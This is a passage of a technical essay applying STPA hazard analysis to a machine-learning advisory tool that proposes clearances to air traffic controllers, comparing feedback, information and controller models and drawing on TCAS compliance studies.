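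The analyst can keep part of the feedback model by writing out the predictions a proposal depends on. For the climb, these might be "A will be 1,000 feet above B before they are 5 miles apart" and "no other aircraft will come within 5 miles of A at the new level". Both are statements about the traffic, so the analyst can label them as feedback and look for ways they could be late, missing or false. Checking the second would have exposed the problem with C. But a program trained to imitate past clearances may never calculate either prediction, and even a full set of true predictions does not include the choice of this clearance over the others.

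The Handbook's reassurance about labels is also weakest when the tool is modeled as feedback. Leveson and Thomas argue that an analyst who mistakes a control action for feedback will find the same scenarios later, and their example is an action that is missing or delayed. A missing or delayed proposal does work like missing or delayed feedback, but the example doesn't cover a proposal that arrives on time and is unsafe to follow.

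## How does advice enter the air traffic controller's process model?

In the second model, the resolution tool sits outside the feedback loop, and an "other information" arrow carries its output to the air traffic controller. The tool still has no row in the table of unsafe control actions, so the analyst again considers it only in the loss scenarios. There, the analyst asks what the air traffic controller came to believe because of the output, whereas with a feedback channel the analyst asks why the output was wrong. The question about belief covers more cases, because a correct output can still leave the air traffic controller with a false belief.

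### Beliefs about the traffic and about the tool

Some of the air traffic controller's beliefs are about present traffic, for example that aircraft A and B are at the same level, 75 nautical miles apart. The controller can check these on the radar display. Other beliefs are about future traffic, for example that A and B will lose separation in 280 seconds, or that the level above A will stay free. No display can confirm these, because they depend on the wind and on what the crews do next.

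The air traffic controller also has beliefs about the tool, including which aircraft it covers, how far ahead it looks, when it tends to err and whether it is running. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls a supervisor's model of the automation the "extra process model". Like the model of the traffic, it can become inaccurate, so the analyst has to look for causes in both. Leveson also argues that people almost always need more knowledge once a computer does the work, and she rejects the idea that they need less training.

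*STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) describes a crash in which a pilot raised the nose while the aircraft was flying too slowly. The pilot believed that the automatic throttle would "wake up" and add thrust, and that both pilots' flight directors, which display steering cues, were off. The first belief was about the automation's future behavior and the second about its current state. Thomas traces both to poor feedback, since nothing showed the pilot the state of the other flight director.

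A machine-learning tool makes the extra process model harder to build. Leveson wants the automation's control algorithm to be learnable and understandable, but a trained program may not follow any rule a person could learn. Air traffic controllers would then have to judge the tool largely from its past outputs, and that experience could become outdated when the developers retrain the tool, even if the display looks the same.

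### How a proposal can bypass the process model

A prediction such as "A and B lose separation in 280 seconds" gives the air traffic controller a possibly false belief about future traffic. The air traffic controller still has to choose a clearance, and that choice also depends on other beliefs, such as which levels are free.

The advisory "Climb A by 1,000 feet" can bypass all of this. Because it already specifies an action, the air traffic controller can accept it and speak it without forming any belief about B, the time remaining or the level above. In the control loop, the proposal goes straight to the control algorithm. The air traffic controller may infer that something must be in A's way, but this inference relies on a belief about the tool and doesn't identify B.

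The missing beliefs can matter after the clearance as well. A and B are within 5 miles of each other from 280 to 320 seconds, so the 1,000-foot gap has to last for those 40 seconds. Suppose that A's crew asks to return to the original level at 240 seconds. An air traffic controller who knows that A climbed, but not why, may see no reason to refuse. This adds another unsafe control action to the two from the feedback model:

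UCA-3: The air traffic controller clears A back to its original level before A and B have safely passed each other [H-1].

To find causes, the analyst can list the false beliefs that a prediction might create. For a proposal, the analyst should also list the beliefs that must be true for acceptance to be safe, and check whether anything would prompt the air traffic controller to form them. A belief that the air traffic controller never formed needs its own entry, because a search for false beliefs will miss it.

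One possible remedy is to display the reason with the proposal, as in "Climb A by 1,000 feet: B at same level, 280 seconds." The air traffic controller can then check and remember the reason, but may read only the proposal when busy.

### Extensions of STPA for people

France (2017) argued in *Engineering for humans* that STPA did not give analysts extensive guidance on why people behave as they do. Her extension to STPA grew from a suggestion by Thomas. Stoll (2020) explains in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* that the extension divides the human controller into three parts: the updating of mental models, the mental models themselves, and the selection of a control action.

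An analyst can apply it in five steps:

1. Identify the person's unsafe control actions, as in ordinary STPA.
2. List what the person has beliefs about. Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, a presentation to which France contributed, divide the process model into process states, process behaviors and the environment. Stoll recommends making one general table of possible beliefs from the control structure.
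3. For each unsafe control action, use the table to find beliefs that could lead the person to take it.
4. Ask how the person came to hold each belief. It may have been false from the start, or feedback, training or experience may have produced it.
5. Ask how the person chose the action, considering skills, goals and time pressure.

Stoll puts the question about choice first. That order suits a proposed clearance because the proposal may have affected only the controller's choice. For a prediction, it makes more sense to start with the controller's beliefs.

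France applied the method to four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation, to compare how the designs would affect the driver's behavior. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied it to pilots' control of pitch during a stall, using scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447. These demonstrations show that the method can be used, but its own developers carried them out.

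*A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) points out that such extensions put the person at the top of the control structure. This placement suits the analysis of supervision, including the air traffic controller's control over the resolution tool.

Other theses from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology model the human controller differently. *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Thornberry, 2014) organizes the analysis around process states, an approach that also works for an automated STPA controller. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) has separate headings for the availability of information, its detection, the process model, the control algorithm and the generation of the action. Separating availability from detection is useful because an advisory can be on the display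 without the air traffic controller noticing it.

Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, builds on France's work with scenario templates for analysts who have little training in human factors. Harrington developed them mainly for managers and organizations, but several fit an air traffic controller well. In one, a person is responsible for verifying an input but rarely encounters errors, so skips the check to save time. In another, a person assumes an input directly indicates the system's status when it measures something slightly different.

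### The extension applied to the proposed climb

The table applies France's method to UCA-2, the climb into the path of aircraft C. The tool has left out C because C is still outside the sector.

| Subject of the belief | Belief that makes the climb seem safe | True state | How the belief could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present traffic | No aircraft is near A at the higher level | True so far | The radar display shows this correctly |
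| Future traffic | The level will stay free | C is about to cross it | The air traffic controller last looked at arriving traffic before C appeared |
| What the tool covers | The tool has checked the climb against all nearby traffic | It has left out C | Training did not explain the limit, and earlier advisories caused no trouble |
| Whether the advisory is current | The tool would withdraw the advisory if the climb became unsafe | It cannot do so until C enters the sector | The air traffic controller has seen it withdraw other advisories |

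The controller's belief about present traffic is true, so better radar would not prevent this scenario. A controller who knew that the tool ignored aircraft outside the sector would have a reason to look for C before accepting the climb. Without that knowledge, the controller may think the advisory makes this check unnecessary.

In the last step, the air traffic controller chooses what to do, and may want to resolve the conflict quickly because another crew is calling. Under this pressure, even a controller with no false belief about the level above A might accept the climb because they never considered whether that level was free.

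Some requirements follow from the table. The display could mark the aircraft that the tool has left out, and training could include advisories that are unsafe because of traffic outside the sector. Developers could also extend the tool's coverage, as suggested under the feedback model, but some aircraft would still be outside any new boundary.

### What a flag should mean

The controller's beliefs about the tool also determine how much an alert should change their beliefs about the traffic. In an invented example, a controller handles 1,000 pairs of aircraft, 20 of which are real conflicts (they would lose separation if nobody acted). The tool flags 19 of these conflicts and 49 of the other 980 pairs.

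| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No conflict | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Before looking at the tool's output, the air traffic controller should put the chance that a given pair is in conflict at 20 in 1,000, or 2%. After a flag, the chance is:

19 ÷ (19 + 49) = 19 ÷ 68 ≈ 28%

The tool flags 95% of conflicts and only 5% of harmless aircraft pairs, but harmless pairs are so much more common that most of its flags are false.

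An air traffic controller who thinks "this flag is probably wrong" is therefore correct. Ignoring the flag would still be dangerous, because more than one flag in four marks a real conflict and a check may take only a few seconds. The belief is part of the process model and the decision to check is part of the control algorithm, so the analyst has to examine them separately. One of Harrington's templates describes a person who disbelieves an input because the state it indicates is rare and nothing else supports it. A controller could do the same here even with a correct estimate of the odds.

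The 28% also depends on the traffic. If only 2 of 1,000 pairs were in conflict and the tool's error rates stayed the same, it would flag an average of 1.9 conflicts and 49.9 harmless pairs, so less than 4% of its flags would be right. An air traffic controller who learned how far to trust the tool in a busy sector could therefore misjudge it in a quiet one.

### What silence should mean

The tool gives no advice on 932 pairs of aircraft, one of which is in conflict. When the tool gives no advice on a pair, the air traffic controller should therefore lower their estimate of the probability that it is in conflict from 2% to about 0.1%. The lack of advice is good evidence that a pair is safe, but only if the tool is running and covers that pair.

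Suppose the one missed conflict is among 50 pairs that involve a newly opened route, and the tool never flags any of them. The chance of a conflict for each of these pairs is 1 in 50, or 2%, the same as it would be without the tool. The other 882 unflagged pairs contain no conflicts. The average across all unflagged pairs, 1 in 932, would overstate the danger for most pairs and badly understate it for those on the new route.

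If the tool is off, silence provides no information about any pair. Suppose that the air traffic controller cannot tell whether it is running and there is a 10% chance that it isn't. The chance of a conflict after silence becomes:

(0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 932) = 2.9 ÷ 938.8 ≈ 0.3%

This is about three times the risk when the controller knows the tool is running. Of the 2.9 conflicts hidden by silence, 2 come from the possibility that the tool is off and 0.9 from its errors. With these numbers, a reliable sign that the tool had stopped would help more than perfect accuracy.

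People often have trouble noticing a missing signal. Leveson describes a nuclear power plant that replaced an analog alarm display with a digital one. The old display's screens went blank when it failed, which operators noticed at once, but the new display's screens froze, so the failure was not immediately apparent. A frozen list of conflicts could mislead an air traffic controller in the same way.

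Silence can also mislead people when no equipment has failed. In an incident that Leveson recounts, an air traffic controller had just taken over a position when she called an aircraft and got no reply. She assumed the crew had already switched to the next sector's radio frequency. Her predecessor's briefing had not mentioned the aircraft, and the next sector did not call to report it missing when it left her airspace. Both seemed to confirm her assumption. In fact, the aircraft had lost communication with air traffic control for an extended time.

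All three silences were consistent with her explanation, but they could also have occurred if her explanation was wrong. To judge what silence means, the air traffic controller needs to know how likely silence would be if there were a problem, which depends on how the system works and whether other people are following its procedures.

A tool can replace some silences with explicit information, such as the time of its last calculation and marks on aircraft pairs it has not assessed. Displaying "no conflict" beside 932 pairs would be impractical, and the message would still need a time limit because the tool predicts only so far ahead. Marking unassessed pairs is also difficult for a machine-learning tool, which may process an unfamiliar route without detecting that it is unfamiliar.

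### Three ways to miss the same conflict

The following scenarios all explain UCA-1, the missing clearance for A and B. In this model, the missing advisory is one cause of the air traffic controller's false belief. If the analyst had drawn the tool as an STPA controller, the missing advisory could itself be an unsafe control action.

Scenario 3 for UCA-1: The air traffic controller gives no clearance because the tool shows no conflict and he or she takes this to mean that there is none. The tool stopped processing new positions two minutes ago, but its display still shows the last results, without a timestamp. The air traffic controller knows that the tool rarely misses a conflict, and nothing indicates that it has stopped. As a result, A and B lose separation [H-1].

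An engineer could add a clock that shows the age of the results and an alarm that sounds when they are too old. The alarm should not depend on the program it monitors, or the same fault could stop both.

Scenario 4 for UCA-1: The air traffic controller gives no clearance because he or she believes A and B are at different levels. This was true several minutes ago, but B has since climbed to A's level under a clearance that the air traffic controller gave and then forgot. The radar display shows the new level, but the air traffic controller has stopped scanning it regularly because the tool usually finds conflicts first. The tool misses this one. As a result, A and B lose separation [H-1].

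Here the tool contributed to the false belief without displaying anything false. Regular scanning used to refresh the air traffic controller's beliefs about every aircraft, including those that were not in conflict. Leveson warns that people may stop making their own predictions and checks if they find few errors in an aid's output. Experiments on reliance can measure how often this happens, but the analyst has to include the scenario regardless of the results.

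Leveson recommends that decision aids provide assistance only on request and that their use should not become routine. Waiting for a request would not work well for conflict alerts, since an air traffic controller who had forgotten B's climb would have no reason to make one. It is more practical for proposals. The tool could display the alert automatically but hide "climb A by 1,000 feet" until the air traffic controller asked for it, so that the controller had a chance to look at the traffic first. The extra step would use up some of the 280 seconds.

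Scenario 5 for UCA-1: The air traffic controller believes that B will turn away in two minutes and therefore gives no clearance. The flight plan in the ground system shows this turn, but B's crew is following a newer plan without it. The tool uses the same outdated plan and shows no conflict. The air traffic controller checks the plan, finds that it agrees with the tool, and moves on to other traffic. B continues straight ahead, and A and B lose separation [H-1].

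One of Harrington's templates covers the case where a person believes that several inputs have different sources, when an error in one would make the others wrong too. *A Human-Centered Approach to Developing Safe Systems* (Daouk, 2002) describes a EUROCONTROL system in which a single function processed flight data for both the planning and the controlling subsystems, which included a conflict detection tool. An error in that function could therefore affect both the tool and other information that a controller might use to check it.

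An air traffic controller's check on the tool can be much less useful when both rely on the same data. Suppose that the tool misses 1 conflict in 20 and the air traffic controller, working alone, misses 1 in 10. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1 conflict in 200. If the tool's misses all come from wrong flight plans that also mislead the air traffic controller, the air traffic controller catches none of them, and both miss 1 conflict in 20.

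Leveson says that a person who monitors automation needs direct input from the sensors to detect errors in the automation. In Scenario 5, the air traffic controller has this input, and the radar display is correct, but it shows where B is, while the error concerns where B will go. The radar reveals the error only when B fails to turn after two minutes, leaving at most 160 seconds before A and B lose separation. Asking B's crew to confirm its route would reveal the error earlier, because the crew would answer from the plan it is following.

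## What if the tool is modeled as a controller?

The third model has a precedent in the cockpit. All large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It tracks nearby aircraft, and when it predicts a near collision it displays a resolution advisory, such as "Descend" or "Don't descend". TCAS cannot move the aircraft, so the pilot flies the manoeuvre. In the 2004 working paper, Leveson applied STPA to TCAS and treated each resolution advisory as a control action, which makes TCAS an STPA controller.

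### Separate lists for TCAS and the pilot

Leveson analyzes one hazard, a near midair collision, which she defines as two controlled aircraft violating the minimum separation standards. She names four inadequate control actions by TCAS (the later Handbook calls these unsafe control actions) and turns each into a constraint on the equipment.

| Inadequate control action | Constraint on TCAS |
|---|---|
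| The aircraft are on a near-collision course, and TCAS gives no advisory that avoids it | TCAS must give advisories that avoid near midair collisions |
| The aircraft are close together, and the advisory reduces their vertical separation | TCAS must not give advisories that reduce vertical separation |
| The advisory comes too late | TCAS must give the advisory while the pilot still has time to act |
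| TCAS removes the advisory too soon | TCAS must not remove the advisory before the danger has passed |

The third constraint depends on people as well as software, and Leveson calls for a human factors analysis to determine how much time the pilot needs.

The pilot is a second STPA controller, with five inadequate control actions:

- The pilot takes no action to avoid a near midair collision.
- The pilot takes an action that does not avoid it.
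- The pilot takes an action that causes a near midair collision that would not otherwise have occurred.
- The pilot takes an action that could have avoided the near midair collision, but takes it too late.
- The pilot starts an avoiding action but stops it too soon.

An analyst can turn these into constraints in the same way. The last becomes the constraint that the pilot must not stop the manoeuvre before the encounter is over.

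None of the five inadequate actions mentions TCAS. They concern what happens to the aircraft, so a pilot who disregards an advisory but still keeps the aircraft apart has committed none of them. Leveson considers whether the pilot follows TCAS only when discussing what would happen if TCAS and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Designers could require the pilot always to follow TCAS, but the analyst would then have to add a sixth inadequate action, in which the pilot does not follow TCAS when the two conflict.

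### The duty to follow a resolution advisory

Regulators now impose that requirement. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against an instruction from air traffic control, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. Pilots must not manoeuvre the opposite way. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the air traffic controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". Until then, the air traffic controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others that the manoeuvre directly affects.

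*Resolution advisories* (2025), by the Swiss aviation authority FOCA, describes the same duty and gives the example of an airliner on approach that has to climb at once because another aircraft is performing aerobatics beneath it. American crews have slightly more freedom, since they may also decline an advisory if they definitely see the other aircraft and can ensure safe separation (Londner and Moss, 2017, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*).

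TCAS therefore passes the authority test, but the resolution tool fails it because air traffic controllers are free to ignore its proposals. The TCAS precedent shows that a system can be an STPA controller without its own path to the aircraft, but not that every tool that proposes a manoeuvre is one. Leveson may have had a broader view of control, since she also calls the air traffic controller's instructions to pilots "advisories (control actions)".

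### How often pilots follow TCAS

The design of TCAS assumes that a pilot will respond after 5 seconds and then accelerate vertically at 0.25 g, but radar data show that many pilots do not. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a study that compared pilots' responses in the Boston area with these assumptions. Londner and Moss analyzed 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016, mostly near large American airports. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, used a year of data from the busiest European airspace.

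| Data | What counted as following the advisory | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Boston area | Meeting the design assumptions for promptness and vertical speed | 13% |
| United States, climb and descend advisories only | Reaching 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% |
| Europe, advisories of at least 8 seconds | Reaching the required vertical speed within 8 seconds | 38% |
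| Europe, advisories of at least 12 seconds | Reaching the required vertical speed within 12 seconds | 55% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how compliance was defined. A climb advisory specifies 1,500 feet per minute, but the American study counted pilots as complying if they achieved little more than a quarter of that. In Boston, another 64% of responses were in the right direction but too slow or too weak.

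In Boston, 23% of pilots went the wrong way, though some of them may have been flying by visual rules. In Europe, 34% were going the wrong way after 8 seconds. An aircraft descending fast when it receives a climb advisory needs time to reverse, so Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, added a second method that allows for initial vertical speed. Compliance varied with the method and the type of advisory, and in the worst cases only about a third of the responses were correct.

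Ignoring an advisory is not always dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an earlier finding that 51% of American resolution advisories occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet vertically. In their own data, pilots followed 45% of advisories during approaches to parallel runways, compared with 62% at other times. TCAS often gives unnecessary alerts during such approaches, and the pilots can often see the other aircraft. Pilots followed only 7% of the advisories that required the aircraft to reverse its vertical direction during these approaches. However, Michalski and Drozdowski found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft at their closest point, and incorrect ones reduced it.

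These figures do not predict how air traffic controllers would respond to the resolution tool. In the European data, a resolution advisory occurred about once every 6,600 flight hours, whereas an air traffic controller might see several proposed clearances in an hour.

Designers can underestimate risk if they assume that pilots are equally likely to respond in every encounter. Londner and Moss simulated nearly 4 million dangerous encounters with different models of pilot response. The estimated collision risk was higher when the probability of a response varied with the encounter than when they used an average, because pilots were less likely to respond in the riskiest encounters. If pilots responded to 66% of advisories on average but to only 50% in the most dangerous encounters, a simulation based on the average would leave 34% of those encounters without a response, when the true figure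 would be 50%. An average acceptance rate for the resolution tool could be misleading in the same way.

### The resolution tool as an STPA controller

In this model, the resolution tool's goal is to keep two conflicting aircraft apart with one clearance. Its inputs are surveillance data, flight plans and the settings the air traffic controller chooses. The advisory is the tool's control action, and the air traffic controller is part of the controlled process.

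The tool's control algorithm is the program that its developers trained. Leveson can write the TCAS algorithm as tables of conditions. An analyst asking why TCAS might give no advisory can look up the conditions for one, see that neither aircraft may be on the ground, and then look up how TCAS decides whether an aircraft is on the ground. Leveson finds, for example, that TCAS may give no resolution advisories just after a pilot restarts it in flight. It gives none below 500 feet, so if it starts with an assumed altitude of zero, it will give none until it receives an altimeter reading. A learned program has no such tables. Its developers can examine the training data and test the output, but they may not be able to trace a missing advisory to a particular condition.

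The tool's process model is similarly hard to examine. Leveson lists the variables in the TCAS process model, such as the range, bearing and altitude of other aircraft. The resolution tool may have something like a belief that the level above A is free, but it has no named variable for this that an analyst could check. The analyst can instead list the facts the tool would need to give safe advice, then check whether its inputs contain them. In the running example they do not, because the tool receives no data on aircraft C until C enters the sector, and training alone could not give it C's position.

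Missing data can also create a false process model. Leveson's modeling language gives each variable an "unknown" value for use at startup or after an important sensor is lost. The developers of a learned tool must decide what input it receives when an aircraft's level is missing. If they enter zero, the tool may treat a cruising aircraft as if it were on the ground.

Finally, the tool needs feedback about what happened to its advice. TCAS can observe the other aircraft and reverse an advisory if that aircraft's crew does not follow its own advisory. The resolution tool can also observe the aircraft, but it can detect a response only after the radio call, the readback and the start of the climb. Suppose the air traffic controller rejects "climb A by 1,000 feet" and clears B to climb 1,000 feet instead. If the tool receives no record of this clearance, it will keep displaying its advice about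 A until B starts to climb. A colleague who takes over the position before then might accept the advice, and both aircraft would climb to the same level.

A record that the air traffic controller accepted the advisory would not be enough, because accepting an advisory does not transmit it. This produces another scenario for UCA-1, in which A and B receive no clearance:

Scenario 6 for UCA-1: The air traffic controller accepts "climb A by 1,000 feet", but another crew calls before he or she can issue the clearance. The tool treats the conflict as resolved and removes A and B from its display. After the call, the air traffic controller sees no conflict on the display and believes that A has received the clearance. As a result, A and B lose separation [H-1].

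The tool and the air traffic controller both have a false process model here, and the display makes the air traffic controller's error more likely. An engineer could require the tool to keep showing the conflict until surveillance data show that A is climbing.

### Actuator or lower STPA controller?

The analyst also has to decide whether to model the person who receives the advisory as a controller or as an actuator, which is a component that carries out a command, such as a motor that opens a valve. Leveson lists the pilot's inadequate control actions separately, as she would for any STPA controller, but she also calls the pilot the actuator for resolution advisories. For the resolution tool, the choice changes what the analyst concludes when the person refuses an advisory.

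An actuator's job is to carry out commands. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) lists 21 ways in which the interactions in a control structure can fail. Several involve an actuator that does not receive, execute or respond adequately to a control action. If the air traffic controller is modeled as the tool's actuator, refusing the tool's advice would count as one of these failures, whatever the reason.

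If an air traffic controller notices C and refuses the advisory that would send A into its path, the refusal prevents a loss of separation, but the actuator model treats it as a malfunction. An engineer trying to fix that malfunction might discourage refusals or let the software send the clearance automatically. Leveson considers the second option for TCAS. It would keep pilots from abandoning a manoeuvre too soon, but the software could then take inadequate control actions itself.

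If the air traffic controller is a lower-level STPA controller, the analyst has to consider that person's process model, control algorithm and feedback. Accepting and refusing the advisory are then both decisions that can be safe or unsafe, depending on the traffic. This model is better for an advisory-only tool because the ability to refuse is one of the main reasons to have a person there.

The actuator model does help with delays and physical limits. Leveson points out that a resolution advisory may have no effect because it exceeds what the aircraft can do. She also discusses dead time, the delay before an actuator responds to a command. For the resolution tool, suppose that the radio call and readback take 15 seconds, the crew needs 10 seconds to start the climb, and the 1,000-foot climb takes 40 seconds. If the developers assume that the air traffic controller will decide in 10 seconds,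 the latest safe time for the advisory to appear is:

10 + 15 + 10 + 40 = 75 seconds before A and B would lose separation

If the air traffic controller takes 30 seconds to check the traffic, the advisory has to appear 95 seconds beforehand. An advisory that appears only 80 seconds beforehand would meet the developers' requirement but come too late for anyone who checks it properly. An analyst who models the air traffic controller as an STPA controller should therefore still ask how long the decision takes.

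### A machine above a person

One objection to this model is that it puts the resolution tool above the air traffic controller, giving it greater authority, even though the air traffic controller can switch it off. The diagram could also mislead people who were not involved in the analysis. A manager who saw the tool at the top might treat each air traffic controller's refusal of its advice as a failure to follow instructions.

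One reply is that control does not imply obedience, and the TCAS data show how often pilots fail to follow an advisory. This explains why an order is still an order when someone disobeys it, but it doesn't show that the tool gives orders. A crew must follow a TCAS resolution advisory unless it has good reason not to, but an air traffic controller can ignore the resolution tool without breaking a rule.

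The analyst could instead place the tool and the air traffic controller side by side, with the advisory as a horizontal arrow between them. This makes the coordination problems that Leveson describes easier to see, including conflicts between the actions of two STPA controllers that influence the same process. In the 2002 midair collision over Lake Constance, a pilot received conflicting instructions from TCAS and an air traffic controller and followed the air traffic controller's, which was wrong. The air traffic controller had no direct information about the TCAS advisory.

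Another type occurs when it is unclear who is in control. Leveson gives the example of a Milstar satellite that was lost after incorrect data was entered in its launch vehicle's software. Nobody had tested the software with the data it would actually use, because everyone assumed someone else was doing so. An air traffic controller might likewise leave the search for conflicts to the tool, while the tool's developers assumed the air traffic controller would find any it missed.

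Placing the tool and the air traffic controller side by side has its own disadvantages. It suggests that they have equal authority, when only the air traffic controller can issue a clearance. A horizontal arrow would also normally mark the advisory as information rather than a control action, so STPA would not examine it for unsafe control actions. The analyst would have to note that the advisory is examined anyway and that the air traffic controller makes the final decision. With those notes, the tool's vertical position in the diagram matters much less.

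### The loop that trains the tool

A learned tool modeled as an STPA controller is also the controlled process in a slower control loop, where its developers are the controllers. The developers choose the training data and the objective (the score that training is meant to improve), and decide when to release a new version. Their feedback comes from tests and operational records, and their process model is what they believe about the tool's performance.

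Operational records can connect the two loops. If developers use logs of accepted and rejected advisories as training data, each decision by an air traffic controller also affects how later versions behave. In this invented example, the tool has given 1,000 advisories:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to follow | 800 | 150 | 950 |
| Unsafe to follow | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

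If the developers train the next version to imitate accepted advice, it will learn from 20 unsafe examples. The rejections are also a poor guide to safety, because only 30 of the 180 concern unsafe advice. In the other 150 cases, the air traffic controller may have been busy or preferred a different clearance.

Now suppose that air traffic controllers start checking less carefully and reject only 10 of the 50 unsafe advisories. The number of unsafe advisories they accept doubles to 40, and the acceptance rate rises from 82% to 84%. Developers who measured quality by acceptance rate would think the tool had improved. To avoid this, they could replay the recorded traffic, including aircraft the tool left out, and calculate whether each proposed clearance would have been safe.

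Developers also need to decide whether a refusal calls for changing the tool or how people use it. IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* urges operators to monitor pilots' responses with recorded flight data and to correct shortcomings through training and awareness campaigns. That makes sense where pilots have a duty to respond. But if an air traffic controller refuses a suggested climb into C's path, the tool needs to change.

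### Methods that bring training into the analysis

Crombie and Byrne included development in their STPA of a real advisory tool at the Aerospace Corporation, an American organization that supports space programs. The tool reads weekly reports by managers who work with the corporation's customers. One language model looks for paragraphs with negative sentiment, which it treats as risks. Another compares the reports and marks a risk for human review if its similarity score between customers is at least 65%. The tool is meant to find problems that affect several customers, such as supply shortages at launch bases.

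Their analysis has 13 control loops. In one, the model's developer sets criteria for tuning, receives the training results as feedback, and compares the false positive rate with the required rate. In another, the chief engineer's office trains managers to report bad news and monitors how many negative items they submit. The second loop matters because even an accurate model cannot flag a problem that nobody has written down. An equivalent for the resolution tool would be a loop that keeps its flight plans up to date.

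Crombie and Byrne identified 69 loss scenarios that led to unsafe control actions and 86 others, and proposed over 100 ways to mitigate them. The mitigations included selecting training data carefully and monitoring the model's inputs and results for data drift, which occurs when new data come to differ from the training data. They also listed a test with a "user feedback loop" for tuning the model that compares reports, a step toward using people's responses to change the tool.

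The number of scenarios does not measure the quality of the analysis. Crombie and Byrne also depart from the Handbook, because some of their hazards, such as flawed model logic, are component faults rather than states of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas would treat these faults as causes. Still, the analysis shows that an engineer can examine training with ordinary control loops, without a special version of STPA.

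Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, changed the method more substantially. They developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. They argue that an analyst cannot easily divide such a program into the usual parts of a control structure, because its control logic is spread across a neural network. RL-STPA therefore works as follows:

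1. Define the losses and hazards, as in ordinary STPA.
2. Divide the program's mission into subtasks, such as takeoff and landing.
3. Train the program on the whole mission, then test it on each subtask.
4. Identify unsafe control actions in each subtask.
5. Look for loss scenarios by varying conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delays.
6. Set limits on where the program may operate, or change its rewards and training conditions to address the problems.
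7. Retrain the program and repeat the analysis.

The researchers tried this on a simulated delivery drone. In obstacle-avoidance tests with a single tree, the drone succeeded in every flight without wind, in 95% with wind of 4.5 metres per second, and in 55% at 9 metres per second. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90%. The researchers traced most failures in stronger wind to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. They then added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report the retraining results.

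Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the original program was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. This is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, which lists a violation of the 0.25-metre minimum distance from obstacles as the first hazard. The drone came closer than that even in the test with one tree and no wind. It reached its destination without a collision, but in STPA the violation is a hazard whether or not a collision follows.

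The drone also acts without anyone accepting or rejecting its decisions. To use RL-STPA on the resolution tool, an engineer could vary the wind, delay the surveillance data and add aircraft just outside the sector, then penalize proposed climbs that lead to a loss of separation. The simulator would also need a model of the air traffic controller. If that model accepted every advisory after 10 seconds, training would reward advice that appears too late for a person to check.

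## What counts as an unsafe control action when only a person can act?

An advisory can lead to a hazard only through what the air traffic controller does or fails to do. Suppose the resolution tool displays "climb A by 1,000 feet" when aircraft C is about to cross A's path at the higher level. If the controller turns A instead, and the turn keeps all the aircraft separated, hazard H-1 does not occur. If the controller accepts the proposal, H-1 occurs, but the control action that made A climb was the controller's spoken clearance.

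The definition of an unsafe control action (UCA) is awkward to apply when only a person can act. Leveson and Thomas define a UCA as a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The tool's environment includes the air traffic controller, who in the worst case accepts a bad climb, so proposing one is unsafe. But in the worst case the air traffic controller also refuses a good climb and then does nothing. On this reading every advisory is unsafe in every context, and engineers can't use the analysis to distinguish safe advisories from unsafe ones.

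One solution is for the analyst to assume, when filling in the tool's entries, that the air traffic controller acts on whatever the tool displays and does nothing when it displays nothing. The analyst makes no assumption about the tool when filling in the air traffic controller's entries. This is an interpretation of the definition, but it fits the separate lists that Leveson made for TCAS and the pilot.

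Analysts in other fields have also applied the categories to software that only informs people. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) counts an incorrect alarm that could sway a physician's decision as a UCA. It reports that this step of STPA needed little modification for AI systems. The four categories did need careful interpretation, because whether something came too late or lasted too long often depended on the people and organisation around the software. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) treats "inform human driver" as a control action of the automated driving system, and separately lists the driver ignoring the information.

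*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) defines UCAs as unsafe "control actions or feedback". Under that definition, an analyst would check an advisory against the four UCA categories whether it was drawn as a control action or as feedback. The analyst would also have to check every radar update and readback, which may be why the Handbook restricts the step to control actions.

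### The form of an entry

The Handbook's form for a UCA has five parts. For the climb into C's path, they are:

- **Source:** the resolution tool
- **Type:** provides
- **Control action:** the advisory "climb A by 1,000 feet"
- **Context:** when C is about to cross A's path at the higher level
- **Link to hazards:** [H-1]

The type is one of four categories: not provided, provided, wrong timing or order, and wrong duration. Leveson and Thomas call these categories "provably complete". An action is either given or not given. If it is given, it may be wrong for the situation, or it may be right but mistimed or of the wrong duration.

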